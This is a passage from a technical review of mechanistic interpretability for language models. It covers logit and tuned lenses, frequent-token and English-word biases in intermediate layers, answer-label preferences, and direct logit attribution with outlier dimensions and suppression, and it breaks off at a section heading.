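The mismatched state gives no information about the output, so the best the second lens can do is to show p̄ everywhere. If it did, its top-1 token would be the most common one in every context and at every layer, including the last. This is the result that Gupta and colleagues expected from an artefact. The difference in loss between the two lenses is

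gain at layer l = mean of D(p_c‖p̄) − mean of D(p_c‖q_c)

and measures, in bits, how much useful context the normal lens decodes. Suppose the first term is 5 bits and the normal lens has a loss of 4.5 bits at layer 1 and 1 bit at layer 25. The gain would then be 0.5 bits at layer 1 and 4 bits at layer 25, so the common words at layer 1 would be mostly what any layer shows when the lens has almost no context to work with.

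A variant could test for bigram predictions. If we swap states only between positions with the same current token, the second lens can still learn what usually follows "of" or "United", but it can learn nothing from the words before. Any remaining gain must come from earlier context. In both versions, we should check that the lens has learned to ignore the irrelevant part of the state, because training starts from a logit lens and 250 steps may not be enough. This variant is also a proposal, since Gupta and colleagues did not train a lens on shuffled states.

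### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which the token that the model finally predicted reached rank 1, using 100,000 prefixes for every model and part of speech. Determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

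These layers are much earlier than those Rathi reported for Qwen3-0.6B using the logit lens, probably in part because this measure counts the first time a token takes the lead, even if the token later loses it.

The base-rate example implies that function words will reach rank 1 early. The predictor without context always ranks "the" first, including in the 5 contexts out of 100 where "the" is the final choice. In those 5, we would record that "the" reached rank 1 at the first layer, although nothing at that layer distinguished them from the other 95. This doesn't happen with nouns, because no single noun is common enough to rank first without context.

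Gupta and colleagues recognise that frequency alone could explain this result. To separate frequency from how easy a token is to predict, they used factual questions that the model answered correctly and whose answers had several tokens, such as "New York City". Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is much easier to guess than "New" was. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Names are not among the most frequent tokens, so frequency can't be the only factor.

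The third token became the top prediction at layer 12, seven layers later than a typical determiner, even though the words before it often make it almost certain. This suggests that determiners appear early in good part because they are so common, though the two experiments used different texts.

Other evidence that easier predictions need fewer layers is mixed. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues gave pretrained models stories about families and varied how many relationships the models had to combine to answer a question. They found only limited evidence of this, as some larger models needed fewer layers to reach plausible answers to the easier questions.

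### Guesses or missing context

Before these experiments, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* had described a model as starting with a guess and refining it. Gupta and colleagues set out to measure this. In their account, attention has not yet gathered enough context in the early layers, and the model has not yet retrieved the facts stored in its middle MLPs. They argue that the best strategy at that point is to guess a common token, and that training naturally leads the model to do so.

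Something similar happens during training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models' outputs first approached overall token frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and only later became more nuanced.

The parallel between half-trained models and the early layers of finished ones is suggestive, but training scores only a model's output, not what a lens decodes from layer 1. Giving frequent words more probability lowers a half-trained model's loss. In a finished model, an early layer's good provisional guess lowers the loss only if later layers use it. They might, because the state is a running sum. Base rates that an early layer adds will still be there at the end, so adding them early is as good as adding them late.

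The deflationary reading is that the early states contain little context that the lens can decode, and the lens substitutes averages for what is missing. This reading agrees with Gupta and colleagues that context is missing, but differs on whether the layers themselves contribute the common words. Gurnee and colleagues reported that the constant b_l dominates in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which favours the deflationary reading. But the first-layer tokens in Pythia-6.9B are varied, so the constant can't fully explain them.

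The tuned lens can't settle this disagreement. Write h̄ for the mean state at layer l. Then

A_l h_l + b_l = A_l (h_l − h̄) + (A_l h̄ + b_l)

The last bracket is a constant, and the lens's predictions depend only on its total. If the layers push every state towards common words, that push is part of A_l h̄. If they don't, training the lens can put the same push into b_l. The predictions would be identical, so even if they matched the output perfectly, we couldn't tell whether the model or the lens supplied the base rates.

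An intermediate state may hold more context than direct decoding recovers. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) runs the state through the model's own upper layers together with one more token, and reports substantially more faithful predictions than from decoding it directly. But when each method is used at its best layer, SimLens's accuracy is within about a percentage point of the logit lens's. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' repetition prompt did no better than the logit lens in the first ten layers, so running the remaining layers has not yet revealed much hidden context at the depths where common words dominate.

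The frequency test covers only base models released between 2019 and 2024, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Hu cites the guess-then-refine account and found that predictions settled late in most of six newer models, but did not group tokens by frequency. Hu also used the logit lens, which would probably not show common words in the early layers even if a tuned lens did.

For early exit, which saves computation by stopping a model before its last layer, it matters more that common words rank first than why they do. Gupta and colleagues warn that early exit conflicts with how these models refine their predictions. If Pythia-6.9B stopped after its first layer and always chose the tuned lens's top-1 token, it would produce the ten most frequent tokens more than twice as often as the full model does on the same prefixes. Sampling from the lens's distribution instead would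 bring these tokens' share close to normal, but would often put them in the wrong places.

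## English words and answer labels in the middle layers

By the middle layers, lenses can decode much more of the context, and base rates no longer explain which token ranks first. Some middle layers still seem to favour whole classes of tokens. When Llama-2 translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word before the Chinese one. Pythia-6.9B's middle layers favour the letter A when the model answers multiple-choice questions.

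### English before Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English makes up 89.7% of these models' training data and Chinese only 0.13%, though that still comes to about 2.6 billion tokens. To tell which language a layer's prediction belongs to, they wrote prompts with one obvious next word, in three formats:

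- Translation: four foreign words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as the French "fleur" (flower), without one.
- Repetition: several Chinese words, each written twice, then one that the model has to repeat.
- Completion: a Chinese sentence that describes a missing word, after two solved examples.

They selected 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so the logit lens gives the probability of both versions directly. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian, where many words take several tokens. For these languages, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word, and dropped any word that starts with the same token as its English translation.

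On translation and completion, all three models behaved alike. In the first half of the layers, neither version had a noticeable probability. Around the middle the English word rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese, the 80-layer model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | More probable version |
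|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

(An even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of 15 bits.)

English also came first in the other languages and in Mistral-7B. The main exception was the task of repeating Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word, or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the middle layers favour English less when a language has its own single-token words.

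A constant bias in the lens could explain only part of this. A fixed bonus for English tokens would not rank "flower" first after "fleur" and "mountain" first after "montagne". But it could rank "flower" above the Chinese word 花 once the layers have raised the scores of both. Subtracting the mean state before decoding would show how much of the English lead comes from this bias.

### An English word or a concept

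Wendler and colleagues interpret these curves as a sign that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language. In their view, these concepts lie closer to the vectors of English tokens because the model was trained on so much English. They prefer this to another possible reading, that Llama-2 translates its input into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back.

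Suppose a state represents only the concept of a flower, not any word for it, and gives "flower" a logit of 8 and 花 a logit of 5. The English word is then exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the Chinese one. If the last layers add 6 to the logit of every Chinese token, 花 becomes about 20 times as likely as "flower".

To support the concept reading, Wendler and colleagues measured how closely a state lines up with the token vectors in the unembedding. They call this the token energy, E:

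E² = mean of cos²(state, token vector) / mean of cos²(token vector, token vector)

The average in the numerator is over all tokens, and the one in the denominator is over all pairs of tokens. In the 70B model, E stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% just as Chinese became dominant. Most of the state therefore lies in directions that barely affect the decoded scores, and these could hold a concept, the context or the target language. But a model that did translate into English could also have the English word in a small part of its state and other information in the rest.

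Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, moved hidden states between prompts in Llama-2 7B. In one experiment, the first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They replaced the hidden state at the last token of the lemon prompt with that of the book prompt, one layer at a time. When the state came from layers 0 to 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. With states from layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone", the Italian word for lemon, and with states from later layers, "libro", the Italian word for book.

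So the state specifies the output language a few layers before it specifies the concept. In this 32-layer model, the English word's probability starts to rise around the middle, when the state already specifies the output language. It is therefore unlikely that the model favours English only until the output language is determined.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged a concept's states over prompts with five language pairs, none of which included English, and inserted the average in place of the word to be translated. The model gave the concept's Chinese word a higher probability with this average than with the state from a single prompt. Several other models, including the multilingual Aya 23 8B, also did better with the average. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the models represent concepts independently of language. The result counts against a separate translation route for every pair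 of languages, but it doesn't rule out a pivot through English. If the model first turned every input into English, all five states would represent the same English word, such as "book", and their average would work just as well.

### Other texts, models and lenses

Later papers often leave out this ambiguity. For example, *LinguaMap* (2026) cites Wendler and colleagues among its evidence for "English-thinking", although they favoured the interpretation based on concepts. It also cites *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025), which does defend the English interpretation.

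Schut and colleagues had four models write sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When the models wrote in Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, whose training covered 23 languages. In Llama and Aya, the words whose English equivalents appeared were mostly nouns and verbs, and seldom grammatical words. These figures count only English equivalents, so they don't show how often French or German ones would appear by the same measure.

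Schut and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the state. The vector was the difference between states for sentences about the topic and states for other sentences. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They take this as a sign that the models choose content words in English. But the models were also trained on far more English text, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept shared across languages.

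The choice of lens matters here too. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match the final, non-English output would erase the effect they were looking for. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared both lenses on the same states, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and exam questions in ten languages other than English. They generated short continuations from intermediate layers and used a classifier to identify the language. They also used a Gaussian mixture model, which compares a state with the typical states for text in each language.

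The logit lens gave English much more probability than the tuned lens and the mixture model did. Those two favoured the language of the question, but their results could mislead. Dumas and colleagues found that the output language enters the state by the middle layers, so a tuned lens could learn to combine it with the concept before the model does. The mixture model's output may reflect the language of the question rather than the language of an answer the model is forming. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method, if any, best reflects what the model does.

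Even with the logit lens, the English lead depends on the model. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation task, English remained a strong competitor in Llama-2-7B, a weaker one in Aya-23-8B and the weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

### Latin letters instead of English words

Something similar happens when a model writes a word's sounds in another script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-13B write the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced "kaduva", in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, the logit lens showed the Latin-script pieces "ka", "adu" and "va". Such pieces also appeared in the upper layers of newer Llama and Aya models, and with five different target scripts.

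These pieces spell the sound of the Malayalam word, whereas translation prompts produce English words with the right meaning. A general preference for English words would not produce "adu". Gurgurov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Japanese models switched between English and Japanese in their intermediate layers, depending on the target language.

They treat their lens results as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct causal evidence, and restrict the count to the last ten layers because the lens is less reliable earlier. For causal evidence they turned to attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin script, then copied the output of one head at a time from the Devanagari run into the Latin run. For each head they measured

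change in log[ Σ exp(z_v) over Devanagari tokens / Σ exp(z_v) over Latin tokens ]

where a token counts as Devanagari or Latin according to its first character. Only a few heads, in layers 20 to 30, had large effects. Copying five of them at every step switched the output from Latin script to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, while five randomly chosen heads never did. In the opposite direction, the five heads switched 77% of outputs. Setting the ten strongest heads to zero switched 20% of Devanagari outputs to Latin script, but no Latin outputs to Devanagari.

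This suggests that Latin script is something of a default, which particular heads override. It doesn't show that the model needs the Latin pieces to find the Devanagari ones. Testing that would require removing the Latin pieces from the state and seeing whether the conversion fails.

### Answer labels

Gupta and colleagues found a different kind of bias when they applied the tuned lens to tasks with a fixed set of answers. These tasks included MMLU, a collection of exam questions with options A to D, and classifying film reviews as "positive" or "negative". Each prompt began with four solved examples, and the researchers tracked the average rank of every label at each layer.

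In Pythia-6.9B, the valid labels reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers. On the exam questions, the leading label then kept changing, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. The other models had similar biases, which were extreme in GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four.

As with "the" in the early layers, ranks can make a small preference look like a large one. If a layer gave A a probability of 0.28 and the other labels 0.24 each on every question, A would always rank first. We would need the labels' average probabilities at each layer and at the output to tell whether the layer really favours A.

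### Moving a sentiment state into an exam question

Gupta and colleagues describe the two stages as collecting the valid options and then reasoning about them. To test this without a lens, they saved the state from which the model would answer a film-review prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an exam question. They then counted how often the output was a letter from A to D, one of the two sentiment labels, or something else.

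When the inserted state came from an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter, evidently because the remaining layers could recover the task from the exam question through attention. When the state came from beyond a transition around the middle of the network, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead, even though everything before the inserted state belonged to an exam question. States from these later layers largely determined which set of labels the model would use.

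This is good evidence for a change between the two stages, but it doesn't test the lean towards A or "positive", because either sentiment label counts as a success. It also doesn't show that the reasoning happens in the later layers. One could test this by checking how often the output matches the answer the model would have given to the original review. If the two nearly always matched as soon as sentiment labels appeared, the state at that depth would already contain the choice between the labels.

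They also used the tuned lens to predict where the transition would occur, choosing the first layer where the valid labels fill the top ranks. For exam questions, the top four tokens had to be the four answer letters, and for reviews, the top two had to be "positive" and "negative". The predictions agreed with the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but in Llama3-8B the predicted layer was too late.

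The criterion seems too strict. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, "neutral" was among the top tokens for reviews, although it was not one of the options. On exam questions, the top four tokens early on sometimes included only three of the four letters, or had one of them in lower case. In one film-review example, several layers ranked "positive" first and second, with and without a leading space, so "negative" could not be in the top two. The state can therefore determine the kind of answer well before the exact labels fill the top ranks.

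### When a preference depends on the task

A lean towards A on exam questions doesn't imply that the same layer favours "A" in a news article. To allow for this, we can calculate the log-ratio separately for each kind of context k:

log₂[ q̄_l(v | k) / p̄(v | k) ]

A preference is conditional if this value is clearly above zero in some kinds of context but not in most. The mix of texts can hide or exaggerate such a preference. Suppose the word for a flower comes next at 100 positions, 90 in English text and 10 in Chinese text. Also suppose that the output always gives nearly all its probability to the right word, while a middle layer always gives nearly all of its probability to "flower". Over all 100 positions, the layer's average probability for "flower" is only 100/90, or 1.11, times the output's, a log-ratio of 0.15. The log-ratio is about zero in the English text but very large in the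 Chinese text, where the output gives "flower" almost no probability.

The order of the options is the easiest thing to vary when testing the lean towards A. If each question is asked in all four rotations of its options, every option appears under every letter once, and each letter is correct equally often. Any lean caused by an excess of correct A's in the sample should then disappear.

If the lean remains, the layer could favour either the letter A or whichever option comes first. Reversing the letters without moving the options separates the two, as in this invented example:

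| Letters from top to bottom | If the layer favours the letter A | If it favours the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A 0.40, others 0.20 each | A 0.40, others 0.20 each |
| D, C, B, A | A 0.40, others 0.20 each | D 0.40, others 0.20 each |

The solved examples need the same changes, and their answers should use each letter equally often, because the model may copy a frequent one.

For film reviews, we could replace "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad", or with two arbitrary letters whose meaning the examples make clear. If the middle layers then default to "good", they probably favour positive judgements in general. If they have no default, the preference was for the word "positive". Swapping the meanings of the two letters would show whether the layers favour a particular letter or a particular judgement. In each version, the final output must still solve the task,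 or a change in the middle layers could just reflect a failure to interpret the prompt. Gupta and colleagues report no tests with reordered options or renamed labels.

A test for English words should vary the input and output languages independently. Bayazit and colleagues did part of this by leaving English out of the translation prompts while still tracking English answers. We could also track the German word alongside the English one when the model translates from French into Chinese, then repeat the test with the languages' roles swapped. If English consistently scored higher than every other language absent from the prompt, that would suggest the layers favour English whatever the prompt's languages, at least in translation. Ordinary text would need a separate test, because Schut and colleagues found that Llama and Aya seldom decode to English for grammatical words.

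## What each layer adds to or takes from a token's score

When the state after layer 45 of Llama-2-70B decodes to an English word, any layer up to that point could have raised the word's score, because each layer adds an update to the state. To find out which layers did, we have to examine the updates one at a time. Direct logit attribution does this by splitting a token's final logit into one part for each layer.

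### Splitting the final logit

Write u_l for the update that layer l adds, and L for the number of layers. The final state is

h_final = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(L−1)

and in a model with RMSNorm the logit of token v is

z_v = w_v · (g ⊙ h_final) / σ

where w_v is the token's vector in the unembedding, g is the normalisation's learned scale, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is the root mean square of the final state's entries.

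Only σ prevents us from splitting this into a simple sum, because it depends on all the updates together. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore take its value from the model's actual run and hold it fixed. The rest is linear, so the logit becomes

z_v = C_emb(v) + C_0(v) + … + C_(L−1)(v), with C_l(v) = w_v · (g ⊙ u_l) / σ

C_l(v) is layer l's contribution to the token's logit, and C_emb(v) is the embedding's. The same formula works for a layer's attention and MLP parts separately, or for a single neuron. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean is also linear, so the decomposition still holds, but LayerNorm's learned shift adds a fixed amount to each token's logit that doesn't come from any layer.

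In the invented four-layer model, layer 0 adds 4 to the score for "the", layers 1 and 2 add nothing, and layer 3 subtracts 4. A lens would have shown "the" as the top token after each of the first three layers.

C_l(v) is also how much the logit would fall if we deleted the layer's update but kept every other update and σ the same. McGrath and colleagues call this the direct effect. It excludes any changes the deletion would cause in later layers. In Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model whose weights are not public, early layers had almost no direct effect on the leading token, yet replacing their outputs had a large total effect. So a layer can matter even if its contribution is near zero. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, also warn that the method degrades with distance from the unembedding. The sum is exact at any depth, but more of an earlier layer's effect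 reaches the output through other layers.

Holding σ fixed also excludes a side effect of actually deleting components. Deletion usually shortens the state, so the model divides by a smaller σ and all the logits change by the same factor. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that this can outweigh the effect on the token of interest. In GPT-2, the measured change in the raw logit had the opposite sign to the change predicted from the contributions.

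### Why contributions need centring

Because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, a layer that adds 5 points to every token has a contribution of +5 to "the" and no effect on the prediction. The usual remedy is to subtract the layer's average contribution over the vocabulary V:

Ĉ_l(v) = C_l(v) − (1/|V|) Σ_w C_l(w)

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, get the same result by subtracting the average token vector from w_v before projecting. They write that the centred value measures how much a component raises the token's probability. That is only roughly true. For a small contribution, the change in the natural logarithm of the probability is

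Δ ln p(v) ≈ C_l(v) − Σ_w p(w) C_l(w)

which subtracts an average weighted by the tokens' probabilities, not a plain one. Suppose a layer adds 2 points to "the", 3 points to "a" and nothing to the other 50,000 tokens. The centred contribution to "the" is almost exactly +2. But if "the" and "a" are the only likely continuations, "the" becomes less probable, because its rival gained more. When the question is which of two tokens a layer favours, it is safest to compare their contributions directly, since neither kind of centring affects the difference.

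### Why subtracting lens readings gives a different answer

It might seem simpler to decode the states before and after a layer with the logit lens and subtract the logits. But the lens normalises each state by its own σ. If σ_l belongs to the state before the layer and σ_(l+1) to the state after it, and lens_l(v) is the logit decoded before the layer, the difference is

lens_(l+1)(v) − lens_l(v) = w_v · (g ⊙ u_l) / σ_(l+1) + (σ_l / σ_(l+1) − 1) · lens_l(v)

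The last term comes from rescaling what was already in the state. Suppose the lens gives "Paris" a logit of 6, and the next layer adds a vector that has no direct effect on any token's logit but doubles σ. The lens logit drops to 3, as though the layer had suppressed "Paris", while direct logit attribution gives the layer a contribution of zero. Centring the logits doesn't fix this, because the gaps between the tokens' logits also halve.

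Lens differences and direct logit attribution both add up to the same final logit, but they divide it differently among the layers. Lens differences describe how the decoded prediction changes with depth. Direct logit attribution is the better measure of what a layer adds to the final score.

### The average update

We can now define a layer's context-free preference for a token as its average centred contribution over many contexts:

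B_l(v) = mean of Ĉ_l(v) over contexts

Because this formula has no softmax, averaging the contributions gives the same result as averaging the updates and then projecting them, provided that we first divide each update by the σ of its own context. In a given context, the difference Ĉ_l(v) − B_l(v) is the layer's response to the text.

In this invented example, one layer contributes to three tokens in three equally common contexts:

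| Context | Raw contribution (the, Paris, States) | Centred | Context-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | 5, 6, 1 | +1, +2, −3 | −1, +3, −2 |
| "United" | 3, 0, 6 | 0, −3, +3 | −2, −2, +4 |
| "at the end of" | 9, 2, 1 | +5, −2, −3 | +3, −1, −2 |
| Average | – | +2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

On average, the layer gives "the" 3 points more than either of the other tokens. After "The Louvre is in", it still raises "Paris" most, because its response to that text outweighs the average advantage it gives "the".

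A token's average centred logit at the output is the sum of the average contributions, over contexts, of all the layers, the embedding and any learned shift. If the model gives "the" a high logit on average, the values of B_l("the") show which layers supply it. The average-distribution test cannot show this. The state after the last layer decodes to the model's output, so the test never detects a preference there, even if the last layer adds 3 points to "the" in every context.

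A layer can raise a token's score on average without raising it in every context. Suppose one layer adds 6 points to "the" in the one context out of three where the word is correct, and nothing elsewhere, while another adds 2 points every time. Before centring, both average 2 points, but the spread of contributions is large for the first layer, which responds to the text, and zero for the second.

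A layer's average update could also include a push from earlier layers that the layer amplifies or partly removes. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design and reports that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of the state that enters it. If the incoming states share a constant part, the map turns it into another constant, which becomes part of the layer's average update.

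Chen and colleagues found components in GPT-2 small whose role hardly depends on the prompt. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs once, and traced which components feed the attention heads known to solve this task. They then repeated the trace on matched prompts that didn't pose the task. Known parts of the circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in these traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often. Components in layer 0 appeared almost as often, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term. Because the traces cover only what feeds other components, they don't show which output tokens layer 0 favours.

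### What neurons promote

If neuron j of an MLP adds the fixed vector d_j, scaled by its activation s_j, its contribution to a token's logit is

s_j · [w_v · (g ⊙ d_j)] / σ

Since d_j never changes, a neuron always ranks the tokens in the same order, or in the reverse order when its activation is negative. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues decoded parts of MLP outputs with the unembedding and argued that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, meaning groups of related tokens. For example, when Oskin's model predicted "have" at one position, a neuron in the last layer promoted "have", "has" and "had".

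Lists like this are a weak basis for inferring a layer's preferences without running the model, because they show little about when a neuron fires or with which sign. Oskin estimates that a neuron's fixed vector alone narrows its possible contribution only to about a seventh of the vocabulary. In models with gated MLPs, such as Llama and Qwen, nearly half of the components that carry a prediction have negative activations. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights of four instruction-tuned models for components whose vectors clearly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". When the models judged whether statements were true, some of these components had no effect on the verdict, and others worked against it whether the statement was true or false.

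A neuron's effect on a layer's preferences depends on its average activation, so one that fires at nearly every position can dominate the layer's average update. A neuron that promotes "have", "has" and "had" at only one position in a thousand contributes almost nothing to it.

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in several smaller models that adjust tokens' scores according to their frequency. In any single context, such a neuron favours either common or rare tokens. This preference remains after averaging across contexts only if the neuron's average activation is not zero.

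Entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues also describe, reduce the model's confidence instead. A neuron could do this without favouring any token by adding a vector that lengthens the state but points in a direction the unembedding maps to zero. σ would grow, which would shrink the gaps between logits and flatten the distribution. Because direct logit attribution treats σ as fixed, it would give this neuron a contribution of zero to every token.

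### A constant push towards frequent tokens

The clearest evidence for a context-free preference comes from the end of the network. A logit is a sum with one term for each entry of the vector that the unembedding multiplies, so it can be split by dimension as well as by layer. Macocco and colleagues looked for dimensions of this vector that have extreme values in most contexts. They gave eight models 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions.

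They then set the outliers to zero and checked how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. They also ran this test with every dimension except the outliers set to zero.

| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens predicted, full model | Different tokens predicted without outliers | Most common prediction from outliers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
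| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 | "the" |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 | "the" |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 | "in" |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | "the" |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | a space |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | "I" |
| Gemma2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | a space |
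| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | none above 1,000 |

In the first five models, removing a few dozen outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and made the predictions more varied. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages, "a" for another 5,015, and only 195 different tokens in total. With only the same number of random dimensions left, it predicted more than 7,000 different tokens.

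Macocco and colleagues tested whether this push depends on the text by looking at contexts where Pythia-12B predicts "States". The outliers still added about 5 points to the logit of "the", roughly as much as in contexts where the model predicts "the". The model still predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions favoured it by a larger margin. The same pattern held for other tokens and for the other four models in the group. Macocco and colleagues compare the outliers to a constant term.

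This is a preference for particular tokens regardless of context, and it affects the model's output. Pythia-12B predicts the most frequent words more often than they occur, but removing the outliers makes it predict them too rarely.

It is less certain which layer supplies the push towards frequent tokens. In most of the models, most of the outliers appear only at the last layer. In Pythia-12B, many of them coincide with unusually large entries in the last MLP's output weights and in the final LayerNorm's scale and shift. For example, 20 of the 39 extreme entries in the shift belong to outlier dimensions. In Llama3-8B, the boost seems to come from the MLP alone. So at least part of the push probably enters at the end of the network, not in the early layers where the tuned lens shows common words on top. But the match between large weights and large values is only a correlation, and nobody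 seems to have measured the last MLP's average update in these models.

Setting the outliers to zero also removes any information they carry about the context. Replacing each one with its average would be a cleaner test. If the predictions then stayed the same, only the constant part would matter.

The mechanism does not appear in every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the tokens they favour nearly cancel out, and removing the outliers changes little. In StableLM-12B, removing them does great damage, but they favour no clear set of tokens. A model also does not need outliers to favour frequent words. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier but already overpredicted words such as "the", "that" and "and". Many more outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000. From then on, removing them lowered accuracy, by less than half a percentage point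 at first and by about 3 points at step 16,000.

### Lowering whichever token leads

Late layers can also subtract from a token's score. McGrath and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the centred contribution of every attention and MLP part to the score of the token that the model finally ranked first. Late MLPs often had a negative contribution, which made the model's top answer less likely.

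Choosing the winning token in advance should bias the contributions upwards, because a token usually wins by receiving large positive ones. Negative contributions are therefore more surprising than they would be for a random token. The MLPs also seem to respond to how strongly earlier layers favour the token, since they subtract less when an attention layer that promotes it is removed. Ahmad and colleagues cite a similar finding by McDougall and colleagues, that one attention head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting.

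This is a standing role, but it isn't a preference for or against particular tokens. The MLPs lower "baseball" when "baseball" leads and some other word when that word leads. The average update can hide this distinction. Suppose layer F always adds 2 points to "the", while layer T takes 3 points from whichever token leads, and "the" leads in two contexts out of three:

| | When "the" leads (the, Paris) | When "Paris" leads (the, Paris) | Average (the, Paris) |
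|---|---|---|---|
| Layer F | +2, 0 | +2, 0 | +2, 0 |
| Layer T | −3, 0 | 0, −3 | −2, −1 |

Layer T seems to disfavour "the" only because "the" leads more often. In a real model, a layer like T would, on average, lower the scores of frequent tokens in general. We can distinguish layer T from layer F by averaging each layer's contribution to "the" only over contexts where another token leads. Layer F still adds 2 points there, while layer T adds nothing. A frequency adjustment like layer F's is both a standing role and a preference. McGrath and colleagues followed only the leading token, so their results don't show whether the late MLPs also lower the scores of common tokens that aren't leading.

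### Opposition that is not suppression

Across the 18 models Oskin measured, the contributions that push against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour, which at first suggests that suppression is enormous. Oskin trained six of these models, and the other twelve are open models from GPT-2 to Mistral, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Oskin left out Pythia because its attention and MLP parts work in parallel, and the method assumes that one follows the other.

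The paper's abstract compares the contributions against the token with "the mass carrying" it, and Ahmad and colleagues repeat this wording. The body of the paper makes clear that the contributions against the token are seven times the net. They can't be seven times the total in its favour, because the net would then be negative. If the net is 10 points, the contributions against the token total 70 and those in its favour 80.

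These totals add up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels, which mostly cancel within a layer, so they don't show that any layer lowers the token's score. Much of the opposition could arise by chance. Oskin's main model has 46,080 components. If each moved a token's logit by 0.01 in a random direction, the positive and negative contributions would each total about 230 points, but the net change would typically be only about 2. Any token would face this much opposition, even if the model did nothing specific to suppress it.

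Oskin tested whether models specifically suppress rival tokens, using 100 pairs of positions in each model. The two positions in a pair had the same last four tokens but different confident predictions, so each prediction was a plausible rival at the other position. In at least 95% of the pairs, the net contribution to the rival's score was still positive. The rival scored lower because the net contribution to the predicted token's score was larger, by a median of 3 to 5 points. The negative contributions to the rival's score were no larger than those to any other token's, and Oskin found no circuits that specifically suppress a rival.

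Oskin's result is compatible with that of McGrath and colleagues. Oskin looked for components that push down the losing token, whereas the late MLPs in Chinchilla push down the winner. A layer could reduce the winner's lead in most contexts without specifically pushing down any of its rivals.

### Letter counting

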